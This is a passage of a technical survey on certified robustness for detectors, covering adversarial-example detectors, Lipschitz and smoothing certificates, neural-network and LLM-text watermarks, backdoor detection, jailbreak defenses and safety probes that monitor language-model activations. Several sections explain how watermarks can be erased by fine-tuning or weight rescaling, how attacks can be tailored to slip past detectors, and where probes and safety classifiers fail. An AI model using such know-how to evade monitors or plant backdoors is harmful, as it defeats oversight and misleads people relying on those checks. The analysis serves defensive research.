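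The system can't use the inequality directly because it doesn't have access to x. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume only that q(x) ≥ 0 and reject an input z when q(z) < cLε. Dividing by cL gives q(z)/(cL) < ε. The left side is the usual Lipschitz radius, so this is the basic rule that Wong and Kolter had stated in 2018. Zhang and colleagues present their work as making Tramèr's reduction fast enough to use, but Tramèr had already remarked that certified classifiers give an efficient, approximate version of the detector from his converse theorem.

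### The SortNet results and a missing constant

Zhang and colleagues tested the margin rule on SortNet, a network from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) with a known Lipschitz constant of 1. They compared the margin rule with SortNet's own rule, which refuses an input when the radius SortNet reports is below ε. Both rules caught every attack in the test, and the table gives the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that each rule refused.

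| Budget ε | SortNet's own rule | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 59.0% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% |

Both rules refuse an input when its margin is below some multiple of ε, so on the same network, one can refuse fewer images than the other only by using a smaller multiple. The margin rule's apparently large advantage depends on whether the smaller multiple is still sound.

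SortNet extends a family of networks built for l∞ perturbations, and its Lipschitz constant of 1 applies to each class score separately. No score can change by more than the largest change to any input coordinate, which is at most the l2 norm of the perturbation. Two scores can each change by that much in opposite directions, so the correct constant for the gap between them is 2. A constant of √2 would require the vector of all scores to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the l2 norm, which is a stronger property.

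A network with two scores, x₁ and −x₁, shows the difference between c = 2 and c = √2. Each score changes by as much as x₁ does, so the network meets SortNet's condition. Take ε = 0.4 and a clean input with x₁ = −0.02, for which the second score is higher. The attacker adds 0.4, raising x₁ to 0.38 and flipping the answer with a margin of 0.76. With c = 2, the system rejects the input because the margin is below the cutoff of 0.8. With c = √2, the cutoff is about 0.57, so the system accepts the input and the attack succeeds.

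Zhang and colleagues do not state which constant they used for either column of the table, though their general formula gives √2 for the l2 norm. If they used √2 for the margin rule, its result at ε = 0.3 is a sound guarantee only up to about 0.21. The table suggests an even lower cutoff. The margin rule at ε = 0.5 refuses almost the same share of images as SortNet's own rule at 0.3, and by interpolation its 31.5% at ε = 0.3 matches SortNet's rule at about 0.15. Halving the sound cutoff would be legitimate under the half-radius rule, which gives a weaker guarantee, but the preprint does not describe using that rule.

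The TPR of 100% doesn't confirm the constant, because two other detectors with lower cutoffs and no general guarantee also caught at least 99% of the attacks in the same test. Until someone confirms the constant, 59.0% is the safer figure for a guaranteed detector on this network at ε = 0.3. The preprint's discussion also gives the false positive rate of its fully certified detector at ε = 0.5 as 35% to 41%, but its table gives 58.5%. The lower figures are for the detectors without a general guarantee.

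### Using an attack as the detector

Most classifiers in use have no helpful Lipschitz constant, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one around each input. Their simpler detector, D-Adv, runs its own attack on the received input z, searching within ε for a nearby input z′ with a different answer. Let q(z′) now be the lead at z′ of the class that won at z, which is negative if z′ has a different answer. The estimate is

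L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2·ε),

and D-Adv refuses z if

q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε.

But √2·L′·ε equals q(z) − q(z′), so the Lipschitz estimate cancels out and the test reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. D-Adv therefore rejects an input exactly when its own attack flips the answer or produces a tie.

D-Adv replaces the certified lower bound in the basic rule with an upper bound from an attack, and refuses an input z if the attack finds a flip within ε. This test is sensible because if an attacker moved x to z within the budget, x itself is a flip within ε of z. D-Adv never refuses an input whose true radius is above ε, so it has fewer false alarms than the basic rule. But it may miss attacks, because its own attack can fail to find a flip, and a failed attack proves nothing about the true radius.

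The refined detector, D-lc, also moves from z to a nearby local maximum of the margin and compares the distance travelled with a threshold based on L′. An attacked input tends to lie far from such a maximum. By the triangle inequality, D-lc rejects every input for which the search for z′ finds a flip, and can reject others.

D-lc caught at least 99% of the standard attacks in the tests below. The table gives its false positive rate on two ordinary ImageNet classifiers and on VGG16, a common image classifier, before and after adversarial training.

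| Budget ε | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 with adversarial training | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.6% | 4.0% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.1 | 29.9% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 75.8% | 20.0% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 32.2% | 32.8% | 15.4% |

At ε = 0.5, the detector is useless on the ordinary VGG16, where D-Adv refuses 92.7% of clean images. Each of those refusals comes with an actual label flip, so the basic rule would refuse at least as many images even with a perfect certificate. Adversarial training moves the images away from the decision boundaries and cuts D-lc's refusal rate to 32.2%. However, it loses the method's main advantage, that it needs no retraining, and the comparison does not report how retraining affected the classifier's accuracy. Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed classifier would refuse at most 37.2%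 at the same budget, with a proof that covers every attack, but it needs thousands of runs per image.

### How good the search is

The lower false positive rates on ImageNet partly reflect a weak search. At ε = 1, D-Adv refused 54.8% of clean images on ResNet-50, but a stronger attack in the same preprint flipped 70.3% of images at that budget. D-Adv must therefore have missed flips for many of the clean images it accepted, and with a perfect search it would have refused those images too.

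One likely cause is the search direction. At each step, D-Adv changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the slope, and then shrinks the total change to length ε. This direction is best under an l∞ limit, but under an l2 limit it wastes some of the allowed change on pixels that barely matter. If 1% of the pixel values contribute equally to the slope and account for nearly all of it, moving along the signs is only about a tenth as effective as moving along the slope itself.

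Tramèr's check also raises doubts about the ImageNet results. At ε = 1, D-lc on ViT-B/16 had a false positive rate of 26.6% and missed 0.7% of attacks. The classifier mislabels about 19% of unaltered ImageNet pictures. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves about 54%, which implies a classifier with at least 54% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. That matches the best adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison, though ViT-B/16 was not trained for robustness. Adversarially trained classifiers have improved since then, but more likely the tests did not include the attacks that would get past the detector.

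Zhang and colleagues tried an attack that takes the detector into account. It searches for a wrong answer with the largest possible margin, since a confident wrong answer should be harder for the detector to flip back. On CIFAR-10, both detectors caught all of these attacks. On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, D-Adv's true positive rate fell from 99.5% to 87.4%, while D-lc still caught 99.0%. But the attack does not simulate the detector's ten search steps. An attacker who simulated them could search directly for altered inputs on which they fail. Such inputs exist, since D-Adv missed 8% of ordinary attacks at ε = 0.05 on the adversarially trained VGG16. An appendix to the preprint gives D-Adv's true positive rate on CIFAR-10 as 69% to 96%, which conflicts with the 100% in its main results.

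### Certificates that need the original input

Zhang and colleagues call a detected attack "conditionally certified" if the estimate L′ is at least

L* = (q(x̂) + q(x)) / (√2·‖x̂ − x‖₂),

the smallest constant for which their inequality holds on that pair of inputs. (D-lc uses a similar condition with the peak in place of x̂.) On the ordinary VGG16, 62% to 83% of the successful attacks met the condition, and on the two ImageNet classifiers 63% to 80% did so for D-lc.

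The formula for L* contains the original input x. A tester who made x̂ from x can calculate L*, but an operator who receives only x̂ cannot, and so cannot tell whether the input is certified.

Even in the laboratory, the certificate adds little. For an attack that uses its whole budget, D-Adv's condition simplifies to −q(z′) ≥ q(x). This means that the detector's own search found a change of class, and that the new class leads the attacked one by at least the original margin. The certificate then guarantees that D-Adv rejects x̂, which the tester already knows from running the detector. A certified radius would cover every input within ε of x, but this certificate covers only x̂, because L′ has to be estimated again for each altered input.

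The certified share also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, it was 63.2% for D-Adv under a standard attack and 3.0% under an attack tailored to the detector. A certificate in the usual sense would not change with the attacker's method. Zhang and colleagues raise the 3.0% to 96.5% by taking the largest of several estimates of L′, which makes the detector reject more inputs. Under standard attacks, this raises the false positive rate by as much as 7.3 percentage points. The larger estimate must still exceed L*, and the operator is no better able to check whether it does.

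### The comparison with smoothing

The preprint reports that randomized smoothing rejects attacks poorly. With the basic rule and 512 noisy copies at σ = 0.25, it rejected only 38.5% of attacks on the ordinary VGG16 at ε = 0.05, while also rejecting 46.0% of clean images. A sound rule should reject nearly all of the attacks. The shortfall is probably because the certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier, while Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it flips the ordinary one. An attack can flip the ordinary classifier and leave the smoothed vote almost unchanged, in which case the radius is large and the system accepts the input. The guarantee holds only if the system returns the smoothed classifier's answer.

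Another reported failure comes from the number of copies. On ImageNet, the false positive rate of smoothing rises from 51% at ε = 0.5 to 100% at ε = 0.6. With 512 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, smoothing at σ = 0.25 can certify a radius of at most 0.55, so the rule rejects every input at ε = 0.6.

On an ImageNet image, D-Adv took 0.19 seconds and D-lc took 0.42 seconds, while smoothing with 512 copies took 3.76 seconds.

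## Certificates for changes to weights, backdoor triggers and embeddings

The smoothing and Lipschitz proofs work for any list of numbers, not just pixels, so they also apply to a neural network's weights and to the embeddings that represent words inside a language model. A certificate for weights or embeddings can be as sound as one for images, but it is useful only if a real attacker's changes to them are small in l2 norm.

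### Ownership marks in a network's weights

A company that suspects a competitor of copying its classifier can check the competitor's network for a watermark. To create one, the owner trains the original network to assign wrong labels to a secret set of images, called the trigger set. An independently trained network would rarely assign the same labels, so a network that assigns most of them is probably a copy. A thief will try to erase the watermark by altering the weights, usually through further training (fine-tuning).

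*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole network as the detector's input. The score is the share of trigger images that get the planted answers. The tester adds Gaussian noise to the weights, measures the score, repeats this 10,000 times and takes the median. The percentile bounds of median smoothing give a lower bound on that median after any weight change of a given l2 norm.

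The table gives this lower bound for an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with text superimposed on the trigger images. The last column shows how far Bansal and colleagues could reduce the network's ordinary accuracy with a deliberate weight change of the same length.

| Change to the weights | Certified trigger score, σ = 1 | Certified trigger score, σ = 1.2 | Ordinary accuracy after an attack |
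|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 100% | 76.2% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 98% | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 74% | 56.1% |
| 1.4 | 0% | 24% | 32.0% |

If the owner accepts half of the planted answers as proof of ownership, the watermark provably survives every weight change with l2 norm below 1 at σ = 1, and below 1.2 at σ = 1.2. It lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 89.3% to 86.0% at σ = 1 and to 84.2% at σ = 1.2.

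Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further than the certificate covers. One pass through the training data moved them by 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 19.93 at 0.001. Bansal and colleagues estimate that an attacker would move the weights out of the certified region after 0.03 to 0.3 of a pass.

They argue that a radius above 1.8 would be meaningless, because a change of that length can reduce the network's accuracy to 8.4%, no better than guessing. But that figure is for the worst change of length 1.8, and a thief looks for a change that preserves accuracy. Fine-tuning can move the weights 20 units and leave the network accurate. A certificate with a radius of even 2.85 would have to cover useless networks as well as accurate ones, so the l2 norm of a weight change is a poor measure of how much accuracy a thief has to sacrifice.

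A thief can also leave the certified region without any training. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU layer by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten changes the weights greatly but leaves every output the same. The tester still adds noise of the same size, which may now be large enough relative to the reduced weights to hide the watermark. The tester would have to undo such rescaling before adding noise.

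In practice the watermark survived larger changes to the weights than its certificate covers. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed score was still 100% after 50 passes of fine-tuning at either learning rate. It fell to zero when the attacker used a much higher learning rate, penalised large weights and trained on the original network's outputs. The test requires access to the suspect network's weights. The certificate limits evasion but not false accusations, which Bansal and colleagues rule out by assuming that independently trained networks fail on the trigger set.

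### Backdoored classifiers

An attacker who trains a classifier, or tampers with its training data, can plant a backdoor. The classifier then assigns every input that contains a particular pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose, and works normally on other inputs. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) certifies a detector that inspects a trained classifier for backdoors. The detector has access to a small set of clean images, but not to the training data or to any image with the trigger.

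CBD's statistic, the local dominant probability, measures whether one class intrudes on the neighbourhoods of all the others:

1. Take one image from each of the K classes.
2. Run the classifier on noisy copies of each image (1,024 in the tests) and record the share of copies assigned to each class.
3. Average these shares over the K images and take the largest average.

With four classes and little noise, a clean classifier assigns nearly every noisy copy to its own class, so each average is close to 0.25. If a backdoor instead makes the classifier assign 40% of the noisy copies of the other three classes' images to class 4, the average for class 4 is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

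To set the alarm threshold, Xiang and colleagues train up to 100 clean classifiers of the same design on their small image set and compute the statistic for each. With 100 comparison classifiers and a significance level of 5%, CBD raises an alarm when the inspected classifier's statistic exceeds those of at least 95 of them. Classifiers trained on so little data sometimes have very high values, so CBD can discard the top 10% or 20% as outliers. This lowers the threshold and weakens the limit on the false alarm rate. As the number of comparison classifiers grows, the limit approaches 5% if none are discarded and 24% if the top 20% are. The proof assumes that properly trained clean classifiers tend to have lower values than the comparison classifiers, which held in the tests.

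### Which triggers CBD must find

The detection guarantee follows from the smoothing theorem. Let Δ be the l2 norm of the trigger. Let π be the share of noisy copies that go to the attacker's class when the image contains the trigger, taking the lowest share among the K images. Removing the trigger moves an image by at most Δ, which lowers Φ⁻¹ of its share by at most Δ/σ. If every image's share is still above the alarm threshold s, their average is too. CBD therefore detects every backdoor with

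Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)).

This is the evasion radius of a smoothed detector with vote threshold s. With σ = 1 and s = 0.3, a trigger that works on 90% of noisy copies is certain to cause an alarm if its length is below 1.8. For a trigger that works on only 50%, the limit drops to 0.52.

The guarantee covers the triggers an attacker usually wants, which are too faint for people to notice and robust enough to survive a camera or image compression. To escape it, the attacker must make the trigger larger or more fragile. The operator does not know Δ or π, but if CBD raises no alarm in the example, the operator can conclude that, apart from sampling error, no trigger with an l2 norm below 1.8 can send 90% of the noisy copies of every test image to one class.

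Xiang and colleagues tested CBD on 50 random triggers per dataset, all with an l2 norm of at most 0.75. The guarantee covered 98% of the attacks on GTSRB (traffic signs), 84% on SVHN (house numbers), 98% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on TinyImageNet (small photographs). In the same order, CBD detected 100%, 100%, 98% and 72% of the attacks, with false positive rates of 0%, 0%, 6% and 10%. These are the best results over several noise levels and outlier settings, so a user who must choose the settings in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

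They then tested three well-known triggers, choosing the noise level using only the comparison classifiers. The table gives the share of 20 backdoored classifiers that CBD detected, then the share the guarantee covered. CBD discarded no outliers and raised no false alarms.

| Trigger | GTSRB | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 75% / 5% | 75% / 45% | 50% / 5% |
| Chessboard pattern | 95% / 80% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 90% |
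| Blended picture | 80% / 20% | 80% / 75% | 45% / 30% |

Xiang and colleagues attribute the low certified rates, such as those for the square on traffic signs, to the size of the triggers. CBD neither detects nor certifies WaNet, a subtle trigger that differs from image to image, because WaNet doesn't survive noise. They point out that this also allows a majority vote over noisy copies to disable WaNet with little loss of accuracy. An operator could combine the two defences, but neither guarantee would cover a large trigger that survives noise.

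### From images to generated images and text

A ball in a space that a network has learned may contain few of the changes an attacker would make. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to the code from which an image generator makes a picture. Cohen and colleagues' theorem then covers every picture made from a nearby code, but not edits to a photograph's pixels. For a second certificate, Zhang, Hu and colleagues randomly flip yes-or-no concepts, such as visible features of a bird, and bound the number of flips that the classifier tolerates, which is easier to interpret than a distance between codes.

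*A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) certifies a detector of machine-written text. While a language model writes, a second network selects tokens (words or pieces of words) and makes them more likely. The detector later checks the whole text for this watermark.

Gaussian noise has no meaning for a word, so they add it to the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the detector. They also shuffle the tokens within groups of λ. If a share p of the noisy copies count as watermarked, the two certified radii are

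σΦ⁻¹(p) for the embeddings, in l2 norm, and λ(2p − 1) for the order, as the total number of places that tokens move.

### Why an embedding radius is not a number of words

About 80% of the embedding radii in Feng and colleagues' test were above 20. To interpret this number, they measured the distance between the embeddings of different tokens, which averaged 3.2. They concluded that a radius of 20 protects the watermark against about 44 random replacements on average. Their arithmetic is roughly right, since replacing m tokens changes the text's embedding by about √m × 3.2, which reaches 20 at 39 replacements.

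An attacker can choose replacement words whose embeddings are far from the originals. If some pairs of tokens lie 8 apart, seven such replacements have a combined l2 length of about 21, which exceeds a certified radius of 20. Calculating how many word replacements are guaranteed to stay within the radius therefore has to use the largest distance between any two embeddings, not the average. The radius also depends on the arbitrary scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding and the noise by ten, and adjusting the detector to match, changes no decision but turns a radius of 20 into 200.

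Deletions are even harder to certify. Removing the first token of a 200-token text moves the other 199 by one place. At the chosen λ of 200, even a vote of 99% gives an order radius of 196, so the formula doesn't cover this one deletion. For pure reordering, the formula is too cautious at this setting, because a group of 200 tokens covers the whole text and a full shuffle removes whatever order the attacker gave it.

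Feng and colleagues also claim in their theorem that both radii hold at the same time. This is generally false, because a change that reaches either radius can lower the vote to one half, leaving no margin for the other. The claim is true when the shuffle covers the whole text, since order then has no effect.

The detector did resist some rewriting in practice, although no certificate guarantees this. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased texts sampled from LLaMA-7B, the detector still flagged 70% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.8%.

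### Counting edits instead

*RS-Del* (2023) certifies robustness to changes bounded in edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. It adds noise by deleting random elements from copies of the input, then classifies each copy and takes a vote over the results.

Suppose an attacker replaces r words, and each noisy copy drops each word independently with probability q. All the replaced words are dropped with probability qʳ, and the remaining text could then equally have come from the original. The attack can therefore lower the vote by at most 1 − qʳ. The same bound holds for insertions and deletions.

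With a 99% vote under majority rule, q = 0.9 guarantees the decision against any 6 edits, and q = 0.99 against any 66. But the classifier then receives only a tenth or a hundredth of the words, respectively. For a 200-word text, that is about 20 words or 2, and a watermark spread thinly over the text would be hard to find in so few.

*RS-Del* says the Neyman–Pearson proof used for Gaussian noise seems impossible to adapt to edits, because the set of sequences within r edits has an awkward shape. Instead, it bounds the vote for one altered sequence, then finds the lowest bound over all sequences within r edits.

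*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also rejects Gaussian noise for text. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers past a language model's safeguards. Instead of adding Gaussian noise, it randomly removes parts of the user's query. It leaves the operator's instructions and the chat format intact, on the assumption that the attacker controls only the query. As with Li's certificate for network traffic, the guarantee depends on that assumption.

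### From a probe's radius to the input

Developers also monitor language models with probes, which are small detectors that read a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text). Some are meant to detect deception or harmful requests. Like any linear detector, a linear probe has an exact certified radius R, measured here around the activations.

An attacker could use this ball directly only by editing numbers inside the running model. Someone who sends prompts changes the words, and the activations change as a result. A guarantee about prompts needs two more numbers. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the layers between the word embeddings and the probe, and let D be the largest distance between two embeddings. Replacing m words moves the activations by at most L × D × √m, so the probe's decision is safe if

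L × D × √m < R.

If L = 100 and D = 8, the bound allows one changed word to move the activations by up to 800, so the probe's output is guaranteed only if R is above 800. An L of 100 is optimistic for standard transformers, because there is no general limit on how much attention can magnify a change.

*WARP* (2026) certifies robustness to changes in a transformer's inner representations, but not to changes in the text. It adjusts one inner layer until selected examples get the right answer with a margin of at least γ, then certifies a radius of at least γ/(2L) around each example's inner representation. The constant L, which comes from the adjusted layer and the final weight matrix that follows it, limits how fast the answer changes as the representation moves. It doesn't limit how far a changed word moves the representation.

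Smoothing can avoid the need for the missing constant by treating the language model and probe together as one yes-or-no detector and deleting words at random from the prompt. But the language model must run on each altered copy of the prompt, and a certificate may need thousands of copies.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tried to verify three safety classifiers that filter prompts, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and trained to recognise toxic content. It represents regions of harmful content as boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, and calculates exactly whether the whole box scores above the alarm threshold. For each classifier, every box tested contained a point that the classifier would let through. This proves that the classifiers fail the specification, but a point in such a box need not correspond to any prompt that a person could write.

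### How far activations move without an attacker

The same prompt can produce different activations depending on how many prompts the server processes in the same batch. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on 768 probes in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size moved the activations by a median of about 1% of their length.

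Rounding differences changed few verdicts. For probes that read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts differed between runs with different batch sizes or number formats. In 32-bit arithmetic with only the batch size changed, none of 201,960 verdicts changed. For probes that read the 20th generated token, the rate rose to 2.8%. It was 0.15% where both runs had generated the same tokens and 12.9% where the texts differed, because rounding had changed which token the model chose and the probe was reading a different text.

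A radius below about 1% of the activations' length therefore may not cover the difference in activations between two servers. A larger radius covers the rounding but not the different text that rounding can produce. Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they must classify harder inputs at low false positive rates.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results for changes meant to imitate an update to the language model. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect toxic comments from embeddings of length 1, then added random noise to the test embeddings and rescaled them to length 1. At σ = 0.02, the AUC fell from 85% to 50%, the level of guessing. The classifier's confidence was still above 80% for 72% of its mistakes.

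Sahoo and colleagues describe this noise as a shift of about 1°. But their formula adds 0.02 times a Gaussian random number to each of 896 coordinates, which gives the noise a total length of about 0.6 and shifts the vector by about 31°. Relative to the vector's length, this noise is about 60 times the rounding noise that Khatri measured, so the two studies do not conflict.

Random noise is also much weaker than an attack of the same length. For a linear classifier, noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate moves the score about as much as the worst-case change of length σ. A decision with certified radius R flips with probability Φ(−R/σ), so a true collapse at σ = 0.02 would mean most radii were well below 0.02.

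Another result from Sahoo and colleagues casts doubt on the collapse. In one version of the test, they added the same vector to every embedding, which shifts every linear score by the same amount and can't change their ranking, except very slightly through the rescaling. The AUC depends only on the ranking, yet they report that it fell to around 50% in this version too. The code may have done something other than what the paper describes. They also caution that their noise may not resemble a real update, so the reported fall from 85% to 50% needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

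### Monitors that cannot warn near their training data

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) works forward from the input to the activations, a step that a probe's radius does not cover. Its monitor is for a neural network that steers a vehicle, and it warns when an input is unlike the training data. In its simplest form, the monitor records the lowest and highest value of each chosen neuron over the training set and warns when a new value falls outside that range.

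Small changes in lighting can push a neuron's value just outside the monitor's range and cause a false alarm. Cheng therefore allows every input coordinate of each training example to change by up to Δ, and calculates limits on each neuron's value layer by layer. The monitor widens its ranges to include these limits, so it provably gives no warning on any input that differs from some training example by at most Δ in every coordinate. A change with an l2 norm of at most Δ cannot change any coordinate by more than Δ, so the guarantee also covers the l2 ball of radius Δ around each training example.

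On a laboratory race track, this cut the false positive rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected about as many unusual scenes, such as darkness or ice on the track. The guarantee doesn't cover normal scenes far from every training example, and it doesn't limit how many anomalies the monitor misses. Wider ranges make misses more likely, and Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms rarely gave any warning.

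## How the choice of norm sets the guarantee

Most certificates for detectors use the l2 norm because Gaussian noise and orthogonal layers make it easy to handle, but attackers have no reason to prefer it. An attacker may shift every pixel by a barely visible amount, which the l∞ norm measures, or delay part of a recording by a second, which neither norm measures well. An l2 certificate still covers some of these changes. For a fixed l2 radius, the size of the l∞ changes it is guaranteed to cover shrinks as the number of coordinates grows.

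### Why Gaussian noise certifies a ball

The density of Gaussian noise at a point depends only on the point's distance from the centre. When an attacker adds δ to an input, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by a distance of ‖δ‖₂. The overlap between the old and new distributions depends on that distance and on σ, but not on the direction of the shift. The smoothing theorem therefore gives the same radius in every direction, so the certified region is an l2 ball.

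Smoothing with noise other than Gaussian can give guarantees for norms other than l2. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, cite earlier proofs that Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise, gives a guarantee against perturbations bounded in the l1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes). One kind of discrete noise gives a guarantee against perturbations that change a limited number of coordinates.

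### One linear detector in three norms

The linear detector with weights (3, 4) has a margin of 12 at the input (3, 2). Its exact radius depends on which norm limits the attacker's perturbation.

| Norm | What the budget limits | Cheapest attack | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | sum of all changes | (0, −3) | 12/4 = 3 |
| l2 | Euclidean length | (−1.44, −1.92) | 12/5 = 2.4 |
| l∞ | largest single change | (−1.71, −1.71) | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 |

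Under an l1 budget, the attacker does best by putting the whole change on the coordinate with the largest weight, 4, so the certified radius is the margin divided by 4. An l∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker can change both by the full amount, and the certified radius is the margin divided by 3 + 4 = 7.

The divisor is the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest value w·δ can take when δ has norm 1. The dual of l1 is l∞, the dual of l∞ is l1, and l2 is its own dual. A Lipschitz certificate must likewise bound the score's slope using the dual of the norm that limits the attacker.

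Each radius covers attacks that the others miss, so a larger number in the table doesn't mean a stronger guarantee. The change (−2.9, 0) is within the l1 radius but outside the other two. The change (−1.7, −1.7) is within the l∞ radius, but it is just outside the l2 radius, with an l2 norm of 2.404, and well outside the l1 radius, with an l1 norm of 3.4.

### The cost of covering every pixel

Suppose an attacker may change each of d coordinates by at most ε. The squared l2 norm of the change is a sum of d terms, each at most ε², so

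‖δ‖₂ ≤ √(dε²) = ε√d.

Under an l∞ budget of ε, the largest perturbation in l2 norm changes each of the d coordinates by ε and has length ε√d. An l2 ball therefore covers the whole l∞ budget only if its radius is at least ε√d, so a certified l2 radius of R guarantees an l∞ radius of R/√d.

Blum and colleagues say that computer vision researchers often study a budget of 8 levels per pixel, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, the required l2 radius is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) and 12.2 for ImageNet (d = 150,528). Smoothed classifiers certify radii far below the ImageNet radius. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ, so a radius of 12.2 needs σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a colour value. Judging by its certified accuracy at radii 1.5 and 2.0, Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1 would cover the 8-level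 budget for between 5% and 10% of images.

A budget of 2 levels on CIFAR-10 is more realistic because it requires a radius of only 0.43. Blum and colleagues trained a smoothed classifier for this radius and reported the best certified accuracy at the time, but doubted that smoothing could reach 70%. Hedayatnia and colleagues reported 62.8% at the larger radius of 0.5, so their certified accuracy for the 2-level budget is at least 62.8%.

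An l2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet guarantees that the decision stays the same when every colour value shifts by up to 0.0013, or a third of one level. It also covers a change of up to half the range in a single colour value if the others stay fixed.

The converted radius has to hold for the worst-case detector, so it can be smaller than a given detector's true l∞ radius. A linear detector with weights (0, 5) and a margin of 12 has an l∞ radius of 2.4, but dividing its l2 radius by √2 gives only 1.70. For a linear detector that uses only one of 150,528 coordinates, the converted radius is 388 times too small. With weights (3, 4), which are nearly equal, and the same margin of 12, the converted radius is 1.70 and the true radius is 1.71.

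### Why different noise does not remove the √d

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give equally natural guarantees for other norms. Blum and colleagues proved that the noise has to grow with the dimension for every p-norm with p above 2, including l∞.

Their theorem concerns a smoothed classifier that keeps its answer under every change within the budget whenever the top two vote shares differ by more than g. It requires this for every possible base classifier, which is what makes smoothing attractive in the first place. For an l∞ budget of ε, the noise must then have an average variance per coordinate of at least

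ε²d(1 − g) / (800g²).

The proof has three steps:

1. Choose a base classifier that tells noisy copies of x from noisy copies of x + δ as well as possible. The guarantee has to hold for this classifier too, so the two clouds of copies must overlap heavily.
2. A cloud overlaps heavily with a shifted copy of itself only if it is spread out, in the direction of the shift, over a distance comparable to the shift.
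3. The l∞ budget forms a cube, whose corners are up to ε√d from the centre. At least d/2 directions at right angles to one another lead to points nearly that far away, and the noise must spread correspondingly far in all of them. By Pythagoras' theorem the squared spreads add up to a multiple of ε²d², or ε²d per coordinate.

An l2 ball of radius ε reaches only ε in any direction, so the same argument doesn't require the noise per coordinate to grow with the dimension d. For l∞, Blum and colleagues remove the noisiest coordinate, apply the theorem to the rest, and repeat, which shows that at least 99% of the coordinates need noise whose variance grows in proportion to d.

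The constant of 800 makes the bound loose. With g = 0.5 (a vote of 75% to 25%), the bound requires a noise level of at least ε√d/20. For the 8-level budget this is 0.61 on ImageNet, which would badly obscure a picture, but only 0.09 on CIFAR-10, which is harmless. Gaussian noise needs about 30 times as much in both cases. The theorem bounds the tail at only one point, so it doesn't support Blum and colleagues' further conclusion that independent noise must be heavy-tailed (very large values are fairly common). Gaussian noise isn't heavy-tailed, and it satisfies the guarantee once σ is large enough.

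Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, narrow the gap for noise that is symmetric, independent and identically distributed across coordinates. Their proof uses a detector that depends only on the sum of the coordinates, which for a picture is its total brightness. The noise values in the d coordinates partly cancel, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who lowers every coordinate by ε lowers the sum by εd, because the changes all have the same sign.

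Suppose this detector raises an alarm on a share p of the noisy copies. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean, shows that the threshold lies at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p)) from the sum for the clean input. The attack covers that distance when

ε = σ / √(2(1 − p)d),

so no certificate based on p alone can give a larger l∞ radius. At p = 0.99 the limit is 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise certifies 2.3σ/√d, so with the same σ and the same vote, other noise of this kind can improve on it by a factor of three at most.

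Kumar and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise of several shapes and found that, at a given σ, the shape made almost no difference to the vote, which is another way the noise could have helped.

Uniform noise certifies a much smaller l∞ radius than Gaussian noise, even though it fills a cube, the shape of an l∞ ball. If the noise in each of the d coordinates is drawn uniformly from −b to b, moving the input by 2b/d in every coordinate leaves an overlap of only about 37% between the old and new cubes. A base detector can give one answer throughout the old cube and the other answer outside it, so the vote can flip even if it was unanimous. For b = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the certified l∞ radius is therefore below a twelfth of one level, whereas Gaussian noise with the same variance certifies about three levels at p = 0.99.

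### What the limits leave open

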